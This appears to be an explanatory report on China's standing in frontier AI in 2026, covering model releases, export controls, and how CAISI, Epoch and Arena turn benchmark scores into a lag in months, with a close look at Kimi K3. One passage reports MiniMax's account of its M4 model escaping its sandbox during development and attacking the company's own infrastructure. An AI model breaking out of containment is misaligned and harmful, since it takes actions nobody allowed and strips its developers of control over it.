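# China's position in frontier AI and the pressure to release powerful models

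## The developers, their models and the ways a model can be released

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model with general capability at or near the highest of its time. Today's frontier models are large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word, then trained further to answer questions, write software and operate a computer. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. In most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, and people who oppose slowing AI development in the United States often cite this short gap as their reason.

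Definitions of the frontier differ on whether they include unreleased models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, counts the most capable models "available at a given time". This definition can miss part of the frontier because a company may use a stronger model internally than any it sells.

The frontier also moves quickly. In 2026, OpenAI released the GPT-5.5 model family in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 at the start of September, according to its *The demand for frontier intelligence*. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the scale of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but ninth in September after newer American models had passed it, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*.

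### Who builds them

OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI, which some reports from 2026 call SpaceXAI, makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in the field for its Llama models. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), three of these American companies launched new flagships within ten days in November 2026: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google completed its Gemini 4 line between 10 and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November.

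China's AI developers include technology giants with older businesses and start-ups that do little except build models. Among the giants are Alibaba, the online retailer, which makes Qwen; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; and Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat. DeepSeek is the start-up best known abroad. Others include Moonshot AI in Beijing, which makes Kimi; Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, a Tsinghua University spin-off that makes GLM; and MiniMax in Shanghai, which has reached the fourth generation of its M series. Several companies have also entered from other industries, including Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares these entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash deciding to build language models from scratch.

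The American companies are much larger and richer. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put Anthropic's annualized revenue in November 2026 at $81 billion and OpenAI's at about $70 billion. If both estimates are right, the six Chinese companies together earn about $15 billion a year.

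DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. It is no longer short of investors, though. Peng (2026) reported in October that the company was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.

Investment in data centres shows the same imbalance, though the size of the gap is less certain. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates for 2025 of at least $350 billion in AI capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google, and less than $40 billion by China's major cloud providers. In a footnote, Luong gives a Bank of America estimate of $98 billion for China.

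Most leading Chinese developers have published the weights of their best models, while most leading American developers have kept theirs private. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model. Users can reach a closed model only through a service that its developer or a partner runs.

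There are exceptions on both sides. Meta published Llama's weights with some restrictions. Alibaba kept its November 2026 flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed and published a small related model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*.

Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a House committee in April, said that companies release free models to gain users, especially developers who watch their costs, although American companies have earned far more direct revenue by charging for closed models. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, adds that releasing the weights helps companies short of chips, because other companies can then run the model on their own computers. Moonshot, for example, had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it launched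 Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity to meet demand. Luong leaves open whether China's preference for open models is a strategy or an adaptation to necessity, and Alibaba's change of course suggests that a company may stop releasing its models openly when it has one it thinks it can sell.

### Compute, export controls, distillation and benchmarks

Compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. They measure a training run's compute by the number of arithmetic operations it used, abbreviated as FLOP. Luong's figures for 2025 are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a ratio of about 33 to 1.

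An export control is a legal limit on supplying a product abroad, usually a requirement that the seller obtain a licence. The United States has required licences to ship Nvidia's H100 AI chip to China since 2022. On 19 November 2026, it extended licensing to large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad, as reported in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

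Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, distilled the reasoning of its R1 model into smaller ones that cost less to run. American and Chinese companies are quarrelling over distillation without the owner's permission. This is one part of what can be called following, which covers all the ways a developer gains from coming second. A follower can also read the leader's published methods, buy training data that has become cheaper, and use its limited compute on techniques it already knows will work.

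A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or software repairs, that testers use to compare models. Because a model can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, some organisations combine many of them into a single score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, drew on 39 benchmarks when Luong wrote in March 2026.

### Four decisions

Training a model, using it inside the company, offering it as a service and publishing its weights are four separate decisions, but people often treat them as one when they talk about "releasing" or "stopping" a model.

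Training begins with pretraining, a long run on many chips that gives the model its basic capabilities. Post-training then refines how it handles particular tasks. Chan drew this distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) ("SI", for superintelligence, is the outlet's word for AI), because a shortage of compute mainly hurts pretraining while a shortage of other models' outputs mainly hurts post-training. A model can be late because its training is unfinished, rather than because its developer is withholding it. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that training was still under way and the launch could slip into 2027.

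A developer can use a working model for its own programming and research before anyone outside the company has seen it. The model doesn't bring in subscription revenue yet, but it can help build the next one. Internal use also has dangers. Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026) relays MiniMax's account of one incident. During development, the company says, its M4 model found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and chained several of them together. It escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it was running, gained access to the host system and attacked the company's own infrastructure. Keeping M4 off the market would not have prevented this, because it happened before the model went on sale.

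A developer that offers a model as a service lets outsiders send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API), while the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partner controls. The developer can refuse certain requests, close an account, change the model or withdraw it. Anthropic has committed to keeping Claude Fable 5.2 available until at least 9 November 2027, after which it may switch the model off. However, the developer or its partner has to supply the compute for every answer.

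Publishing a model's weights gives control of the model to whoever downloads them. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, allowing developers anywhere to download, run and adapt the model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

Only this fourth decision is irreversible. If a developer discovers a dangerous capability a month after publication, it can delete its own files and release a safer version, but every copy on someone else's machine will keep working. Anyone with a copy can also train it further, for example to remove its refusals, and share the result. A CBS News headline reads *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Altered versions multiply quickly, and most are made for ordinary purposes. By March 2026, Hugging Face, the main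 website for sharing models, held more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen.

A released model cannot be recalled, but running it may require hardware that most people don't have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even compressed to four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly five times the 288 gigabytes of memory that Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* lists for Nvidia's Rubin chip. Running the full model therefore requires owning or renting a rack of servers, which rules out most individuals but few governments or well-funded criminal groups.

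A developer can reverse the other three decisions by stopping the training run, shutting down the internal model or closing the service. But some consequences will outlast the reversal. A rival that has recorded a million answers for distillation keeps them after the service closes, and a thief who has copied the weights of a closed model keeps the copy permanently.

A developer's lag is the time between the date when the leading models reached some level of capability and the date when its own models reached it. There are two ways to measure this, because a model exists inside a company before the public can use it. The release lag uses the dates when the models became available to the public, and the development lag uses the dates when they existed inside the companies. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in June, and a Chinese company finishes an equally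 capable one in August and releases it in September, the release lag is three months and the development lag is seven. Outsiders can find the exact date of a release, but they usually have to estimate when a company finished a model.

### Withholding and pacing

Withholding a model means keeping a finished model unreleased, releasing it late, releasing it only to selected users, or releasing it with some capabilities restricted. A closed model on general sale does not count as withheld, even though its weights stay private.

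Developers often combine these forms. When MiniMax began selling M4 in December 2026, it reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity capabilities, reserved a separate Cyber edition for security research institutions that meet its requirements, and withheld the weights for a few weeks of internal and outside safety reviews. Anthropic similarly sells two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it to organisations that pass its verification programmes and, through a security product, to its enterprise customers.

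Pacing, unlike withholding a model, means deliberately slowing the growth of capability, and it concerns the decision to train. A company that withholds a model without pacing continues to train the next one, perhaps with the withheld model's help. Its lead in released models shrinks, though its lead in the models it has developed internally may not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was writing about pacing when he said, in an essay that Qian quotes, that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

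Competitive pressure works against both. It is the loss a developer expects, for itself or its country, from releasing later than a rival. The commercial pressure is easy to underestimate. MiniMax had been falling behind its Chinese competitors, and its shares rose by as much as 48% the day after it launched M4.

### Main events, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model that costs less than comparable American ones.
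- April 2026: DeepSeek previews V4 and claims large gains in knowledge, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks unaided.
- July 2026: Moonshot launches Kimi K3 on the 17th and publishes its weights on the 27th.
- September 2026: Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier", a call to slow the development of the most capable models.
- September 2026: OpenAI shelves the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Reuters report that cites The Wall Street Journal.
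- December 2026: MiniMax puts M4 on sale on the 3rd and holds its weights for safety reviews, with publication planned within weeks.

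## How the distance in months is measured

The lag in months is calculated from test scores, not measured directly. Testers give models tasks and record their scores. Someone then looks up when the leading models had the score that the follower has now.

Imagine a chart with dates along the bottom and capability up the side. One rising line follows the best American models, and a lower one follows the best Chinese models. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the gap in score. To find the gap in time, start at the Chinese line today, move left at the same height until you reach the American line, and count the months. If the American line is straight, a division turns one gap into the other:

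lag in months = gap in score ÷ points the American frontier gains per month

The lag in months is the gap in scores divided by the rate at which the best score rises, and that rate can change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among models without this ability, the best score had risen by only 6 points a year. A seven-month lag therefore used to mean a gap of 3.5 points and now means about 8. Two commentators can both be right when one says the gap is widening and the other says it is steady, if the first is measuring in points and the second in months.

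A lag also measures past progress, so Chinese developers who are seven months behind may need more or less than seven months to reach today's American level, depending on how fast they improve.

### How CAISI turns scores into months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's AI testing body. In May 2026, it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models, and explained how it had arrived at a lag of about eight months (CAISI, 2026).

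CAISI treats models as students sitting an exam and borrows a technique from educational testing called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between the two:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are e raised to the power θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. This is why CAISI can describe each model with one number. Doing so requires the strong assumption that a stronger model has the same advantage in hacking as in geometry.

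Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so CAISI takes a grid of results, with models on one side and tasks on the other, and finds the abilities and difficulties that fit it best. For the V4 evaluation, it used 35 models and 16 benchmarks. It weighted five domains equally (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weighted the benchmarks equally within each domain. These weights affect the result because V4 did very well in mathematics and badly in abstract reasoning. CAISI ran V4 on three mathematics benchmarks but only one in abstract reasoning, so that single test may have counted for as much as the other three together.

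CAISI reports models' abilities on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. An increase of 200 points multiplies the odds of solving a given task by about 3, and an increase of 400 points multiplies them by 10.

In the last step, CAISI picks out each country's frontier models, which it defines as those with higher ability than any earlier release from that country. It plots their ability against release date and fits a straight line for each country. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag in months. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), both lines start in the period of OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason.

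### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, at 1,260. At a factor of 3 per 200 points, the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 12.5 times as high (3 to the power 2.3). If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. Using a factor of 10 per 400 points gives a ratio of 14, and the success rate is still about 93%.

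CAISI found V4 about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. If the two models are equal, the American frontier gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is about 54 points a month, which triples the odds of solving a given task roughly every four months.

The overall rating combines very uneven results. These are six of the nine benchmarks on which CAISI ran V4, with two other American models for comparison:

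| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | school competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairs to public software projects | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
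| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| Overall rating | | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 is close to GPT-5.5 on the science questions and far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Part of the contrast comes from the tests, because scores can't differ by much on a test where every model gets around 90% or more.

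The odds ratio of 12.5 is an estimate for a single task, so it won't match any ratio calculated from this table. On PortBench, for example, GPT-5.5's odds are about 4.5 times V4's. A benchmark average includes tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve, which pulls the ratio down.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI found it about level with GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, two fewer than V4's, but CAISI had changed its benchmarks between the two evaluations. The July index used 15 benchmarks in four domains and left out abstract reasoning, where V4 had been weak. The two models scored about the same on several tests. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench and 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, while V4 scored 44% and 74% in the same report. GLM-5.2 did better on the hacking challenges, with 39% against V4's estimated 32%.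 The shorter lag probably reflects both some progress and the omission of abstract reasoning.

CAISI also fitted a separate index for cybersecurity and found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, a little over four months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has estimated that open-weight models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and CAISI's result is near the low end of that range.

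### Epoch's lag, and why 8 points can be four months or seven

Epoch AI, which has the longest series of estimates, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap was never shorter than four months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best Chinese score so far and counts how long ago the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one. It treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It doesn't use a trend line, so the American frontier stays flat until a company releases a model that sets a new record.

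The measured distance changes by weeks or months depending on whether the frontier is treated as a staircase or a line. The table applies both rules to Epoch's scores as of 1 September 2026. The staircase column counts from the first American model that was more than one point ahead, and the trend column counts from the date when Epoch's fitted line for the frontier reached the Chinese model's score.

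| Chinese model | Release | ECI | First American model more than a point ahead | Lag by staircase | Lag by trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6.5 months | 9.2 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months | 8.6 months |
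| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | August 2026 | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.9 months | 6.5 months |

The trend line gives the longer lag in every row. Epoch fits the line through the record-setting models on their release dates, so between records it usually runs above the staircase and reaches a given level sooner.

The staircase column gives the lag on the day a Chinese model is released, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so a long-run average will be higher than most of the figures in that column.

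The table also mixes the lag of a company with the lag of a country. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored higher on Epoch's scale, at 151.0, which was about five months behind the American frontier. In the last week of April, one could therefore put DeepSeek eight months behind using CAISI's figure, or China five months behind using Epoch's.

The scores also have error margins. Epoch's 90% interval for V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2. At 14 points a year, that range alone corresponds to about three months.

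A separate study by Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 points behind. These two numbers seem inconsistent, because at 14 points a year the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch decided that an open model had caught up. ECI scores are estimates, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous, because an open model can pass it even if it is probably the weaker model. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The remaining month is unsurprising,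 because the frontier moves in steps and its speed in the months being compared can differ from its two-year average. Epoch illustrates 8 points with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover.

The four-month estimate depends on the generous rule. It covers open-weight models, not Chinese models specifically, although the two groups overlap heavily.

### Percentages

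In April 2026, The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a much smaller number, a 2.7% performance difference between the best American and Chinese models. It took the figure from Stanford University's annual survey of the field.

The number comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings on an Elo-type scale. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rating, 1,503, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating.

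On this scale, a lead of 39 points means the stronger model's odds of winning a vote are 10 to the power 39/400, or about 1.25 to 1, so voters would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. Most people would probably hardly notice this small advantage in ordinary conversation. But many questions people ask a chatbot are easy enough for both models, so the votes show less about long and difficult work, where CAISI found the largest gaps.

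The percentage has no meaning, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, and the gap would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%. The same problem appears when two scales rate the same models. GPT-5.5 is 57% above DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale and 6% above it on Epoch's.

The Next Web's article compares the 2.7% gap with one of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, which it says spans several major benchmarks. Benchmark percentage points measure the share of tasks solved, so the two figures are in different units and comparing them doesn't show how much the gap has shrunk.

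Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, calculated a gap of 6% for June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%. A series of such figures can show whether the gap is growing or shrinking if they were all calculated the same way, but converting them into months also requires knowing how quickly the leading models improved on the same measure.

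### What can distort a lag

DeepSeek's own results for V4 would give a lag of two months. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, rated V4 below Opus 4.6 by 199 points. A gap that size means Opus 4.6 solves about 75% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

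Developers everywhere like to publish the tests on which they do well, so the reader should treat these comparisons as advertising unless someone else has repeated them. The same caution applies to Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, by the count of scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Public test sets are another source of error. If the questions are on the internet, a model may have seen them during training, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on a particular test. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do more of this, because their models tend to fare worse on private benchmarks than closed models do. It warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too short.

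V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and only 44% on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. That drop by itself is poor evidence that DeepSeek trained for the public test, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini fell just as far, from 73% to 41%. PortBench seems to separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply than SWE-Bench Verified does, whoever made them.

Test conditions can change scores by as much as the gaps between models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on the mathematics benchmarks with a prompt, supplied by Z.ai, that specified how to lay out the answer. Without the prompt, its scores were 5–10% lower. On OTIS-AIME, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% with the prompt and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so the prompt made more difference than the choice of model.

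Evaluators also have to decide how long a model may work. CAISI limited each model to 1 million weighted tokens (words or pieces of words) on PortBench and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and everything it reads, including repeats, counts at a further 2%. Equal token budgets are a reasonable way to compare models, but they don't account for price. CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, a model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Someone with a fixed sum to spend could let a cheaper model work for longer, and might see a smaller gap than CAISI did.

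Even when the scores are right, the dates can mislead, because all of these figures are release lags and a development lag can be much longer. Epoch's data give OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a release date of 16 April 2025. The first Chinese model with a strictly higher score in the September 2026 data is Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026. That is a little over nine months after o3's release and more than 13 months after its announcement. The longer figure is only a rough guide to the development lag, because OpenAI may have improved o3 between December and April, and Moonshot must also have had K2.5 for some time before releasing it.

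Whether the measured distance is too long or too short depends on which side holds its models back longer. Epoch notes that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models, so its figures may understate the true distance. For example, in CAISI's July report, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, while Claude Opus 4.8, which was on general sale, scored 38%. A comparison limited to public models would leave out Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which wasn't on general sale and scored 57%.

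The evaluators have interests too. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, and when it published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, NIST released a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It pointed out that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while the index from the private firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant.

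But Epoch, an institute outside the government, also found V4 just below GPT-5, scoring them at 149.2 and 150. CAISI's main result for V4 therefore looks sound, whatever result the Commerce Department might prefer. The widening of the gap is less certain, because a slope fitted to a small number of frontier models can change with the choice of benchmarks.

In August 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the U.S. House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI had published such results in December 2025, when it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on propaganda or censorship.

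Leaving out censorship results doesn't change a capability score. Withholding model assessments could matter more for the measured lag, and Khanna cited press reports in his letter that CAISI had been blocked from publishing some of its own. If that is true, the published evaluations are a selection, and outsiders can't tell whether it makes the lag look longer or shorter. CAISI had also lost two directors since April. Khanna was arguing a case himself, and the gap he used, three to six months, is mostly shorter than what CAISI had found.

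### Standings in November and December 2026

The estimates from late 2026 are close together. Tom's Hardware reported on 27 November that Epoch put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in a comparison with Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also uses six to seven months. All three probably draw on Epoch's index, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Six to seven months is close to Epoch's average of seven for 2023 to 2025, so this measure shows little sign that China has caught up or fallen further behind.

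Artificial Analysis rates Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, according to Tom's Hardware. This 18-point gap is large, but it can't be compared with gaps from earlier in the year because the firm had changed its method. Converting it to months would require knowing how fast the top scores have been rising on the new version of the index.

The American releases in November immediately widened the gap in score but did not change the release lag, which depends on when American models passed the current Chinese level. That lag will keep growing until a Chinese developer releases a better model than the country's current best. If Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 slips into 2027 and no other Chinese model, including MiniMax's M4, sets a new national record first, a lag of six to seven months in late November will be more than a month longer by early January.

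## Kimi K3 in July 2026: one model, opposite verdicts

Moonshot's Kimi K3 compared very differently with American models depending on the test, so a single lag in months describes it poorly. In the days after Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 (17 July according to Xinhua), K3 took first place in one international ranking but scored less than half as well as the best American models on other tests. Some commentators concluded that the American lead was gone, while others concluded that it was still about six months.

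### The model

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. China's largest models until then, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meituan's LongCat-2.0, had 1.6 trillion, according to *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (Chen, 2026).

K3 uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time. It contains 896 sub-networks, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each piece of text it processes. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion parameters in use at any moment, just under 4% of the total. This design lets a developer make a model much larger without raising the cost of each answer proportionally.

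Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), claimed that K3 was about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into capability, but said it "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in overall performance.

Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot sold access to K3 from the first day but held back the weights until 27 July, the date it had promised. Until then, outside testers could use the model only through Moonshot's service, so the first verdicts came from people who couldn't run it themselves.

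### What each test rewards

The most widely quoted results look as if they came from different models. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported the web design and mathematics scores. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave the index scores. The hacking results are from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and the exact percentages are from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

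| Test | What the model has to do | Kimi K3 | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | build web pages that people compare in pairs | 1,679 | Claude Fable 5: 1,631; GPT-5.6 Sol: 1,618 |
| Artificial Analysis index | nine sets of tasks, many of them office work and coding | 57 | Fable 5: 60; Sol: 59; Claude Opus 4.8: 56 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | solve expert-level mathematics problems | about 39% | close to 90% for some |
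| ExploitBench, score | turn known software flaws into attacks | 32.2% | 76.2% (leading models) |
| ExploitBench, full code execution | take complete control of the target | 0 of 41 tasks | 20 of 41 (average of leading models) |
| The Last Ones | attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | step 17 on average | step 28.5 on average |

Arena's front-end ranking measures how much people like the pages a model makes. On an Elo-type scale, K3's 48-point lead over Fable 5 means voters would prefer its page about 57% of the time. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*, K3 came first in six of the seven kinds of page but only ninth in a ranking for general text. A voter can quickly judge whether a page looks good and its buttons work, but learns little about how the model would handle a much harder program.

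The Artificial Analysis index is broader. scaling01 calculates that 58% of its weight comes from short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. scaling01 therefore treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. K3 does well at this work, coming second only to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, where models produce spreadsheets and other documents from thousands of input files. Those tasks are private, so Moonshot couldn't have trained K3 on them, which makes the result more convincing than a high score on a public test. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026).

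K3 also answered more questions correctly than its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, on a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis (2026), 46% compared with 33%. But its hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a false answer instead of declining to answer, was higher, at 51% compared with 39%.

FrontierMath Tier 4 can separate models that score about the same on easier tests. K3 scored 93.5% and Fable 5 92.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so both were near the ceiling. On FrontierMath Tier 4, scaling01 found K3 still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. An estimate of K3's lag based on this test alone would be longer than seven months.

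The hacking tests require a model to complete a chain of difficult steps. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model can progress from crashing the program to reading or writing its memory, and finally to running any code on the target. K3's 32.2% score came entirely from the earlier steps.

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take over. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Small differences in reliability compound over the attack's 32 steps. If every step were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 93% of steps would finish about 10% of the time (0.93³² ≈ 0.10). A model that succeeded at 99% would finish about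 72% of the time, though the two might look almost equally good on single-step tasks.

With only ten attempts, however, one success is compatible with a true rate between less than 1% and about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders, and UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited them to a selection of tests. Still, K3 performed far worse than the leading American models on both hacking tests and better than GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on the network.

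K3 was probably also behind Opus 4.8 at this kind of work, although the two scored almost the same on the Artificial Analysis index. Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report, about six points more than K3 scored in the later one. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2's score differs by three points between the two reports.

The evaluators did not convert K3's hacking results into months. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, UK AISI based its earlier estimate for open-weight models on 70 tests of narrower skills and planned to run K3 on them once the weights were released.

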